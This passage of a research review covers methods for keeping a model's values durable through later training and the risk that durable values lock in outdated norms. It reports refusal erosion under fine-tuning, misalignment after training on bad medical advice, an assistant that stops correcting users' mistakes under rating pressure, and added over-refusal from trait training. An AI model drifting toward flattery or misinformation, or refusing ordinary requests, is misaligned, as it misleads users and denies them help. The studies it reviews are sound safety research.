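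When a developer averages a model's parameters with older ones after each round of training, the long-run result depends on which older parameters they use. Suppose each round of training weakens a commitment by 10 percentage points. Averaging equally with the previous round's model still loses 5 points per round, whereas averaging equally with the original model never loses more than 10 points in total. Averaging with the original also limits everything else the model can learn, because it halves the parameters' total change each time.

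None of these studies tested plain averaging as a way to preserve values. The closest evidence is Liu and colleagues' experiment with political leanings, which suggests that partly restoring old weights can bring back an old value, whether or not the developer wants that value.

### Holding behaviour near its old behaviour

A penalty on KL divergence from a fixed reference policy limits changes in a model's answers rather than in its parameters. In the idealised calculation earlier, a fixed reference stopped the effects of contrary feedback from compounding over rounds. But developers usually compute the penalty on the prompts in the new training data. If those are all maths problems, the penalty directly protects only the model's answers to such problems.

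That may be why the penalty did little for refusals in Bach and colleagues' experiment. Harmful requests succeeded 33.5% of the time with the penalty and 36.7% without it for Qwen2.5, 43.6% and 44.2% for Llama 3.1, and 17.8% and 16.6% for Qwen3. A stronger penalty, or one that also covered harmful requests, might have worked better. To extend the penalty to harmful requests, the developer would have to know which prompts to include, as with replay.

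Reinforcement learning can keep a model near its old behaviour even without a penalty for moving away from it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared those that did equally well on the new task. GRPO left scores on older skills almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them substantially. The result was similar for a 7-billion-parameter robot model.

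This happens because GRPO is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it generates itself. Suppose a user asks for help with a program and mentions in passing that antibiotics cure colds. At first, the assistant writes working code and corrects the mistake 48% of the time, writes working code without correcting it 32% of the time, and writes faulty code the other 20%. In the ideal case, rewarding only working code removes the faulty answers and leaves the other two kinds in the same proportion, so the assistant corrects the mistake 60% of the time. SFT on example answers that contain only code would reduce this to zero. Both trained versions always write working code, but the KL divergence from the original model is 0.22 for RL and 1.14 for SFT.

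Shenfeld and colleagues proved, in a simplified setting with right-or-wrong rewards, that on-policy training finds the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model among all those that always earn the reward. In a small image-recognition network, they found that KL divergence on the new task (measured in the opposite direction, from the old policy to the new one) accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Parameter changes weighted by Fisher information, which resemble EWC's penalty, accounted for 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

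RL's advantage came from the data it trained on rather than from RL as such. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO did. In the image network, SFT did even better than RL when the researchers chose labels that moved the model as little as possible. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that RL forgets less than SFT, and that SFT forgets much less when its examples come from the current model at the start of each pass through the data. Examples from the original model alone weren't enough. The paper also found that SFT can forget less than RL when the initial policy is concentrated around a single kind of answer.

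On-policy RL requires no old data and no list of commitments. But a model can't learn from an answer it never gives, which is why GRPO couldn't bring some of Liu and colleagues' political models to an even split. The evidence on values is weak because Shenfeld and colleagues trained on one new task at a time and tested mostly skills. The closest they came to testing a value was a benchmark of common misconceptions. They don't know why a larger KL divergence causes more forgetting, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

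Seawell and colleagues' experiment on compassion for animals had the opposite result: coding training weakened compassion with GRPO but not with SFT. The type of reward may explain the difference. A reward for correct answers depends only on correctness, but a reward model scores the whole answer and may give a higher score to one that leaves the animals out.

### Filtering what the model learns

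LifeAlign, the most successful method in the six-task comparison, combines replay with a filter on the parameter changes:

1. The model trains on new and stored preference pairs together. The method multiplies the loss on each pair by (1−p)², where p is the probability the model currently gives to the judges' choice, relative to the reference policy. A pair with p = 0.9 therefore counts for 1% of its usual loss, and one with p = 0.1 for 81%.
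2. The method breaks the resulting parameter changes into separate patterns and discards the weakest, keeping 90% of the total strength (measured in squares).
3. It compares what remains with the changes from earlier tasks and halves the part that overlaps with them.
4. It adds the filtered change to the old parameters.

The filter in steps 2 to 4 prevented most of the forgetting. With replay alone, scores on earlier tasks fell by 7.0 points. Adding the new loss reduced the fall to 4.5 points, and adding the filter instead nearly eliminated it. LifeAlign also led to less forgetting than replay when Li and colleagues reversed the order of the tasks. With a Mistral model, however, its final score was only 0.7 points higher than replay's.

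The method doesn't require the developer to list any commitments, but it has two weaknesses as a way to preserve them. When the store of old examples is full, the method removes the oldest first, so examples of a founding commitment are among the first removed. Step 3 also treats any overlap with earlier changes as a conflict, so it halves a change that reinforces an old value as well as one that reverses it, and it could slow a legitimate revision just as much.

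Bach and colleagues filter the training examples instead. For each batch, their method sets aside examples with an unusually high or low loss, then calculates how large a gradient each remaining example would produce. It trains only on the fifth of the batch closest to the median. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that succeeded over the same four stages:

| Examples used | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
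|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Medium gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

Some of the benefit comes from training on less data, since random selection also helped. But choosing examples with medium gradients helped much more, and average performance on the new tasks was about the same as with all the examples or better. Choosing examples with the smallest gradients was safer still, but lowered performance on those tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The method requires no safety data and no knowledge of what to protect, but it requires 51% more computation.

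Large gradients come from examples that differ sharply from what the model would have written. In this experiment, many were questions answered in one word, where a chat model would normally write more. An example that corrects a bad value could also produce a large gradient, so the filter might reject the examples a developer needs for a revision. The filter could also miss gradual drift. If each month's ratings favour slightly more agreement than the last, there may be no single example that stands out, because the filter compares each batch with a model that earlier batches have already changed.

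### Values from the start of pretraining

All these methods try to protect values that a model already has. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) instead tried to make values more durable by teaching them from the first step of pretraining. Using a constitution of 35 articles, they had another model comment on ordinary documents in the first person, as an assistant with those values would. It commented on about 10% of the documents. A classifier had flagged half of these, by length, as harmful. The comments made up about 0.55% of the training text. The researchers pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens and then fine-tuned it on 300,000 conversations in the same voice.

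One comparison model saw the same comments only in the last stage of pretraining, and another never saw them. All the models had the same fine-tuning. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training, the model with early comments chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the model with late comments. The gap was only about 4 points between smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the advantage may grow with scale.

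The researchers then trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. This weakened every model's values, but the models with early comments still scored higher on the dilemmas and on a test of the constitution. Early comments did not clearly protect refusals. On one set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Replay did more for refusals than half a trillion tokens of annotated pretraining. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the earlier fine-tuning brought the rate back to about 2% for all the models and reversed most of the weakening in their values.

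The values tests compared the probabilities the models gave to multiple-choice options, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they write freely. After the chemistry training, the models could no longer reliably answer with a single letter, so the researchers had to supply the first words of the answer. The advantage on dilemmas also depended on fine-tuning the models on conversations that matched the comments. Minder and colleagues call this link between pretraining and the finished assistant fragile, and don't know whether it would persist after reinforcement learning or hold in much larger models.

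This method is the hardest to revise because the developer must choose the values before pretraining begins. Repeating pretraining every time a developer updated a document like the Model Spec would be impractical. Writing the comments took about 13,000 GPU-hours, roughly twice as many as one pretraining run of the 3-billion-parameter model. For a larger model trained on the same documents, the comments would use a smaller share of the total compute.

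Documents added after pretraining may have a less lasting effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,500 synthetic documents that presented compassion for animals as normal for AI assistants. They trained another copy on a similar number of compassionate answers to questions. Both copies then trained on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. An AI judge scored their compassion on 26 questions:

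| Unrelated examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

After 5,000 unrelated examples, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The document-trained model lost much of its compassion early on, but the gap closed later because the other model's score rose. Ordinary instruction training apparently improves scores on this test regardless of a model's values. The comparison was also uneven because the first copy learned from 27 times as much text about compassion.

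Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that other researchers have found such values more durable, and suggest that the order of training may explain the difference. Their model was already an assistant when it was trained on the documents. Minder and colleagues also used far more text, but the amount of text alone can't explain their result, because their models with early and late comments were trained on the same comments.

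### Rewarding beneficial traits

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make values durable during reinforcement learning (RL). They wrote descriptions of 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model then generated difficult conversations in 12 fields, such as health, law and education, with criteria for a good answer to each. These conversations made up 5% of the RL data for one model. A baseline model received the same amount of training, using only the usual data.

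The model with trait training did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and beneficial behaviour, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The trait rewards seem to have caused the gain, because training on the same conversations with rewards for general helpfulness produced no significant improvement on the tests the researchers checked.

To test durability, the researchers fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice. Such narrow training can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They did the same to a model from before any of this RL. The table shows how far each model's scores fell:

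| Test | Model before RL | Model with trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| General alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following the Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Health advice for professionals | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Models given trait training showed much less damage on other subjects, but only slightly less on health advice, which the harmful examples addressed directly. If the same holds for user ratings, an assistant with this training might still stop correcting medical mistakes once users penalised it for doing so, but it might be less likely to become dishonest about other subjects.

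Jagadeesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They compared the trait-trained model with one from before RL, so they can't tell whether trait training made the difference or whether any long run of RL would have done the same. In a separate test of prompts, they did compare it with the baseline that had equal training. Instructions to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score by 0.25 and the trait-trained model's by 0.12. Instructions to be a careful adviser raised both by about 0.09, so the trait-trained model could still change its behaviour when the change improved its score.

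Trait training requires the developer to choose the traits and write standards for judging them. It also made the model more cautious than the baseline, raising refusals from 1.5% to 2.7% of everyday requests and from 13.2% to 23.9% of prompts in the safety tests. The researchers warn that it could also entrench undesirable traits.

### How many rounds the tests covered

Most of these experiments examined a short sequence of later training, and each test of the two methods designed to make values durable included only one later stage.

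| Method | Tested by | Training stages in the test | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Li and colleagues | Six in sequence | Quality of answers, some about values |
| Replay | Minder and colleagues | One later stage | Values and refusals |
| EWC | Li and colleagues | Six in sequence | Quality of answers, some about values |
| EWC and KL penalty | Bach and colleagues | Four in sequence | Refusals, truthfulness and skills |
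| On-policy RL | Shenfeld and colleagues | One later stage | Mostly skills |
| LifeAlign | Li and colleagues | Six in sequence | Quality of answers, some about values |
| Selection by gradient | Bach and colleagues | Four in sequence | Refusals, truthfulness and skills |
| Early pretraining | Minder and colleagues | One later stage | Values and refusals |
| Trait training | Jagadeesh and colleagues | One later stage | Safety tests and health advice |

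Surviving one later training stage is weak evidence that a value would survive years of changing feedback. Suppose an assistant corrects 90% of mistakes, and each monthly update reduces that rate by 2% of its current value. The first update would lower the rate by 1.8 percentage points, which a test with 500 questions could easily miss. After two years, the assistant would correct only about 55% of mistakes.

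The later stages also differed from years of user ratings. Most covered a new subject, and the bad medical advice was a single, abrupt attack on good behaviour. None of these tests had judges who slowly turned against a commitment, changed their minds and then ignored it. A more realistic test would run for dozens of rounds with such feedback. It would also include some changes that the developer wants the model to accept, because a method that stopped the model from learning would get a perfect score for preserving its values.

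## Simulations and usage data: when durable values become lock-in

A method that preserves a value through years of contrary feedback does so whether or not the value is right. If a company in 1800 had trained an assistant on the moral judgements of its day and made them fully durable, the assistant would still defend slavery today. *ProgressGym* (2024) argues that training on human ratings could lock in present-day blind spots in the same way. People have corrected such mistakes before, as they did over slavery, but they might do so more slowly if they took much of their advice from systems trained on their earlier opinions.

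### Assistants in a changing society

At Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of how this could happen. Every person has a personal assistant. V stands for the person's values, M for the assistant's picture of those values, and E for the social environment, meaning the values that would serve people best in current conditions. The assistant updates its picture with the moving average described earlier, at rate λ. The person learns from the environment at rate w, while the assistant pulls them towards its picture of them at rate α:

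dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

The paper calls α "alignment strength", but α measures how much the assistant influences the person. An assistant could have this influence without trying to persuade anyone, for example by choosing news and drafting messages to suit values its user no longer holds.

Suppose the environment moves at a constant speed v. In the long run V and M move at that speed too, so the second equation requires V − M = v/λ. Putting this into the first gives v = −αv/λ + w(E − V), and the person therefore trails the environment by

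E − V = (α + λ)v/(λw)

With the paper's default rates (α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the lag is 40v, compared with 20v if the assistant had no influence. An assistant that updates its picture faster does less harm. The lag is 22v at λ = 1 and 220v at λ = 0.01. If the assistant never updated its picture, the person would move at only a third of the environment's speed and keep falling further behind.

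Tomašev and colleagues prove that the combined error of person and assistant always rises with α, so the best amount of influence is zero. The assumptions nearly guarantee this result, because the assistant never has information about the environment that the person lacks, so it can only pull people towards an older version of themselves. The proof also leaves out random fluctuations in people's values. At the default rates, the assistant's pull would cut the variance of these fluctuations by about 40%, so some influence could help people with unsettled values in a slowly changing society.

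The researchers also simulated sudden changes, using 1,000 pairs of people and assistants. Recovery took longer when α was higher, especially when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. In one extreme test, people with α = 0.1 adapted quickly, while those with α = 0.5 were still far from the new environment when the run ended 120 steps after the change. The paper calls the second group trapped, but its stability proof implies that they would eventually recover.

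In the model, people keep using an assistant that holds them back, because their chance of using it depends only on how closely its picture matches their own values. If the environment moves steadily at the default 0.002 per step, the gap between person and assistant is 0.02 and the chance of use is 99.8%, however large α is. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". The person and the assistant agree, so the person has no reason to stop using it even when both are far from the environment. Flattery strengthens the trap by hiding any disagreement that remains.

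If institutions follow people's values, the delay slows the whole society. If institutions respond to people as fast as people learn from the environment, the environment would change at half the speed that outside forces such as new technology would otherwise cause. With the assistants' influence at its default level, it would change at a third of that speed.

Values fixed by a developer instead pull everyone towards the same point. Suppose conditions favour values of +1 in one community and −1 in another, and the developer's values are at 0. If assistants give the developer's values as much weight as the user's, then at the default rates the two communities settle at +0.5 and −0.5. This halves the difference between them, even though they have had no contact with each other.

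### When a lag protects people

All these results treat closeness to the current environment as good. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that society could change for the worse, for example by eroding human rights, and that ties to older values might then protect people. The same equations describe both cases:

| Assistant's influence (α) | Lag behind steady change | Gap left 120 steps after a sudden change | Share of a sudden change adopted within 20 steps |
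|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20v | Under 1% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 40v | 6% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 120v | 37% | 20% |

The bottom row is the worst if the sudden change is the abolition of slavery, but the best if it is a wave of hatred against a minority that passes after 20 steps. We can use the model to estimate how much an assistant slows change, but not to judge whether slowing that change would be right.

The researchers' proposed remedy, adaptive alignment, has the same limitation. It reduces α, and can also raise λ, whenever a person's values are far from the environment. During a wave of hatred, it would weaken the assistant's restraining influence on the people who had not yet joined in. The assistant would also need to measure the environment, and the paper says developers would have to rely on proxies. If the proxy were recent approval, the remedy would amount to recency weighting.

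### The Lock-in Hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied a feedback loop in which a language model learns people's opinions through training and repeats them, and people then treat its answers as independent confirmation of what they already thought.

In their mathematical version, n users try to estimate an unknown number. Each round, every user combines a new, imperfect measurement with the model's estimate, which it built from the users' earlier estimates. Let a be the weight the model gives each user's estimate and b the weight each user gives the model's, where 1 means as much weight as their own. Each trip from the users to the model and back multiplies the old evidence by nab. If nab is above 1, the recycled evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the group becomes certain of a wrong answer based mostly on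 its early measurements. If nab is below 1, the group finds the right answer. With 100 users, a and b only need to be slightly above 0.1 to cause lock-in.

That threshold looks easy to reach because a stays the same as the number of users grows. A model that averaged its users' opinions would weight each one by 1/n, so nab would equal b. Lock-in would then require people to trust the model more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each individual less weight as a group grows. The proof also doesn't show how wrong the final answer would be. Independent initial errors across many users would mostly cancel out, but a moral blind spot they all shared would not.

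The researchers next simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 Nano, giving each an opinion on a question from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. An "authority", played by the same model, read all the opinions and sent back a summary, and the simulated people then revised their views. On all four questions, their opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On a question about the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average rose from near the middle to about 0.9.

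This shows that such a loop can produce agreement, but the setup strongly favoured it because the instructions presented the authority as an expert and no new evidence about the questions arrived during the simulation. Averaging the opinions would have kept the group near the middle, so the move to extremes may also come from the language model's tendencies.

The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, which contains a year of chatbot conversations from about 167,000 users of a site that offered OpenAI's models. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts that users mentioned, selected the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. Over the year, these concepts became less varied in conversations with GPT-4 but more varied in conversations with GPT-3.5.

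The main finding is that the trend in diversity turned downwards after each of three switches the site made to a newer version of a model. The researchers then analysed the most active 1% of users, adjusting for each user's identity, the date and other factors. All six measures pointed to lower diversity after the switches, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

A loop through training is only one possible explanation. A new version might refuse more political questions or be better at programming, and either could change what people ask about without changing what they believe. News events or an influx of new users around the same dates could also change the trend, and a four-month gap in the GPT-4 data makes trends harder to estimate. Three switches are also a very small sample, no matter how many conversations the data include. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence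 preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

A company could test the loop directly by randomly assigning users to two new versions that differed only in whether they had trained on recent conversations. If diversity fell equally in both groups, the loop wouldn't be the cause. The company would also have to ask users what they believed, because people can ask about fewer subjects without changing their opinions.

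### Weighing earlier and later selves

Less variety isn't always bad. When a society stops debating slavery, for example, its views become less diverse. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that guarding against harmful drift requires a view about which values are better. It recommends theories for judging whether a person or community has good reasons to see a particular change as an improvement.

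*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) explains why the simplest test, asking people afterwards whether they are glad they changed, fails. A government might nudge someone into adopting a child they don't want. The person may then come to love the child and be glad of the nudge, but the nudge itself produced that approval.

Asking a person both before and after a change can also fail. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a person values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If they adopt, those values will fall to 12 and 8. They would prefer parenthood at both times, but adopting would leave them with a life they valued far less.

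In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) therefore proposes that people decide using a weighted average of their past, present and future selves' values. If the person above gives three quarters of the weight to their present self and the rest to their future self, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. Life without children scores 120, because their values wouldn't change. Pettigrew considers a nudge legitimate only if these weighted values favour it both before and after the nudge. Tomašev and colleagues relate this idea to their own model, where the assistant learns only from a person's past and so gives the person's future selves no weight.

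Taken alone, the formula can favour extreme conversions. Bob, whom a system could turn into a conspiracy theorist, values seeing the theories at −100 beforehand and +100 afterwards. With the same weights, seeing them scores −50, so the influence fails the test. But if the system made him believe so keenly that he valued them at +400, the score would be +25 and the influence would pass. Pettigrew partly guards against this by allowing people to give no weight to selves whose values they find morally abhorrent. But that exception depends on the person's present judgement, so a slaveholder who found abolition abhorrent could use it to ignore any future self who supported abolition.

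Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, raises the strongest objection, which is about how to choose the weights. Fernando wants to promise part of his pension to charity but knows that in retirement he will prefer to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Fernanda wants the portraits now but knows she will later prefer charity. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who resemble the present one, which favours charity for Fernando and portraits for Fernanda. Burri argues that Fernanda could reasonably give her later self more weight because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory could allow this, but only if someone first decided which values were better.

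### Limits on how a system changes people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, focus on how a system influences people's values over time. They distinguish passing wants, practical goals, a person's identity and their deeper values, and propose five constraints on an AI system:

- It shouldn't increase conflict between a person's wants, goals and values beyond a set limit.
- The person should still endorse what happened when they look back on it.
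- It should limit how far and how fast it changes someone's preferences, compared with a chosen baseline.
- It shouldn't make the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate.
- When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

The constraint on factual beliefs is the clearest basis for judging the assistant that stopped correcting people. If the assistant agrees that antibiotics cure colds, it may make users' beliefs less accurate, and their later approval wouldn't excuse that. But this constraint doesn't cover moral disagreements, and the other constraints depend on choices that can be just as controversial. For example, judging a change in retrospect means using the person's final preferences, and by those Bob would endorse his conversion.

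The choice of baseline matters most. If the baseline is how someone's preferences would have developed without the system, a limit on influence could preserve an addiction or a prejudice. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this and say intervention may sometimes be necessary. They also concede that their framework can't determine what a system should do until someone decides which changes count as improvements. The constraints can still be useful because they require a developer to write those decisions down.

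### Fixing a few commitments

A developer could keep some of a model's values relatively fixed and let others change. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a country's own written standard for AI models, with Denmark as the example. Commitments based on human rights and democratic values would stay relatively fixed, while citizens could help revise the rest through repeated rounds of drafting and testing.

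Each provision would be labeled "settled" if deliberation had produced agreement, "contested" if an informed moral disagreement persisted between groups, or "underdetermined" if its drafters had deliberately left it open. A contested provision would include the minority's wording alongside the majority's, with equal standing, so a later majority could adopt a position that others had already worked out. Reviewers could also notice if the same group lost in every revision, which might mean that others had captured the process.

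In simulations by Beltoft and colleagues, the text stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three quarters of the deliberative body acted in good faith. This is encouraging evidence about sabotage, but it doesn't rule out mistakes by a well-meaning majority.

The strongest objection concerns who chooses the fixed commitments. Beltoft and colleagues call this a bootstrapping problem, because the people who first write them need authority that only the finished process could give them. A mistake in the fixed commitments would also be the hardest to correct, as with Norway's constitutional ban on Jews. Making the commitments slow rather than impossible to amend would reduce this risk, because most lasting majorities could still change them after a delay. Beltoft and colleagues do not settle which changes should face a higher threshold or who should have the power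 to make them.

Anthropic already uses a similar division for Claude, combining the fixed prohibitions mentioned earlier with general judgement. It considers such rules predictable and easy to test, but acknowledges that people can apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw. However, it has no fixed procedure for amending the part it expects to revise. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi asks Anthropic to promise that it will at least consult Amanda Askell, who helped write the constitution, and the latest Claude Opus model about any change, and say publicly if it overrides either of them.

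The division works best when the fixed commitments are few and general. A commitment like "Don't mislead people about their health" could last for decades, even as the facts about antibiotics change, along with the best way to correct someone. If the company instead fixed the exact wording of its assistant's corrections, it would soon have to either give bad advice or break the commitment.

### Telling moral learning from drift

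*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that fixing an AI system's values in advance isn't enough, but leaves open how to tell healthy development from drift or manipulation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, offers working criteria for judging changes in users. It counts a change as genuine learning if the user reflects on the chatbot's view and feels that the new position represents their own values. It also accepts changes that follow from correcting a factual mistake. An overseer can check the facts, but the user's feeling is weaker evidence because successful manipulation could also produce it.

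Choices alone can't separate the two, as the kidney-allocation study found, so overseers need evidence about users' reasons. If users say they now rate medical corrections low because blunt ones keep anxious patients from seeing a doctor, the company can test that claim. It can also ask people who have never used the assistant. If these people still favour plain corrections while regular users have turned against them, the assistant may have helped to create the new preference. Counting the regular users' ratings as independent evidence would then repeat the error in Qiu and colleagues' model.

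The assistant can't be the only judge of its own change, because it would assess its new values by those same values. But a company can keep the earlier version of a model and consult it, which nobody can do with a person. The company could give one copy of that version the users' arguments without the ratings, and train another copy on the ratings without the arguments. If only the second copy stopped correcting people, the ratings would probably explain the change better than the arguments do. If the first copy changed too, the arguments might be good, or the model might be easy to persuade. People would then have to examine the arguments, preferably alongside the earlier version's objections.
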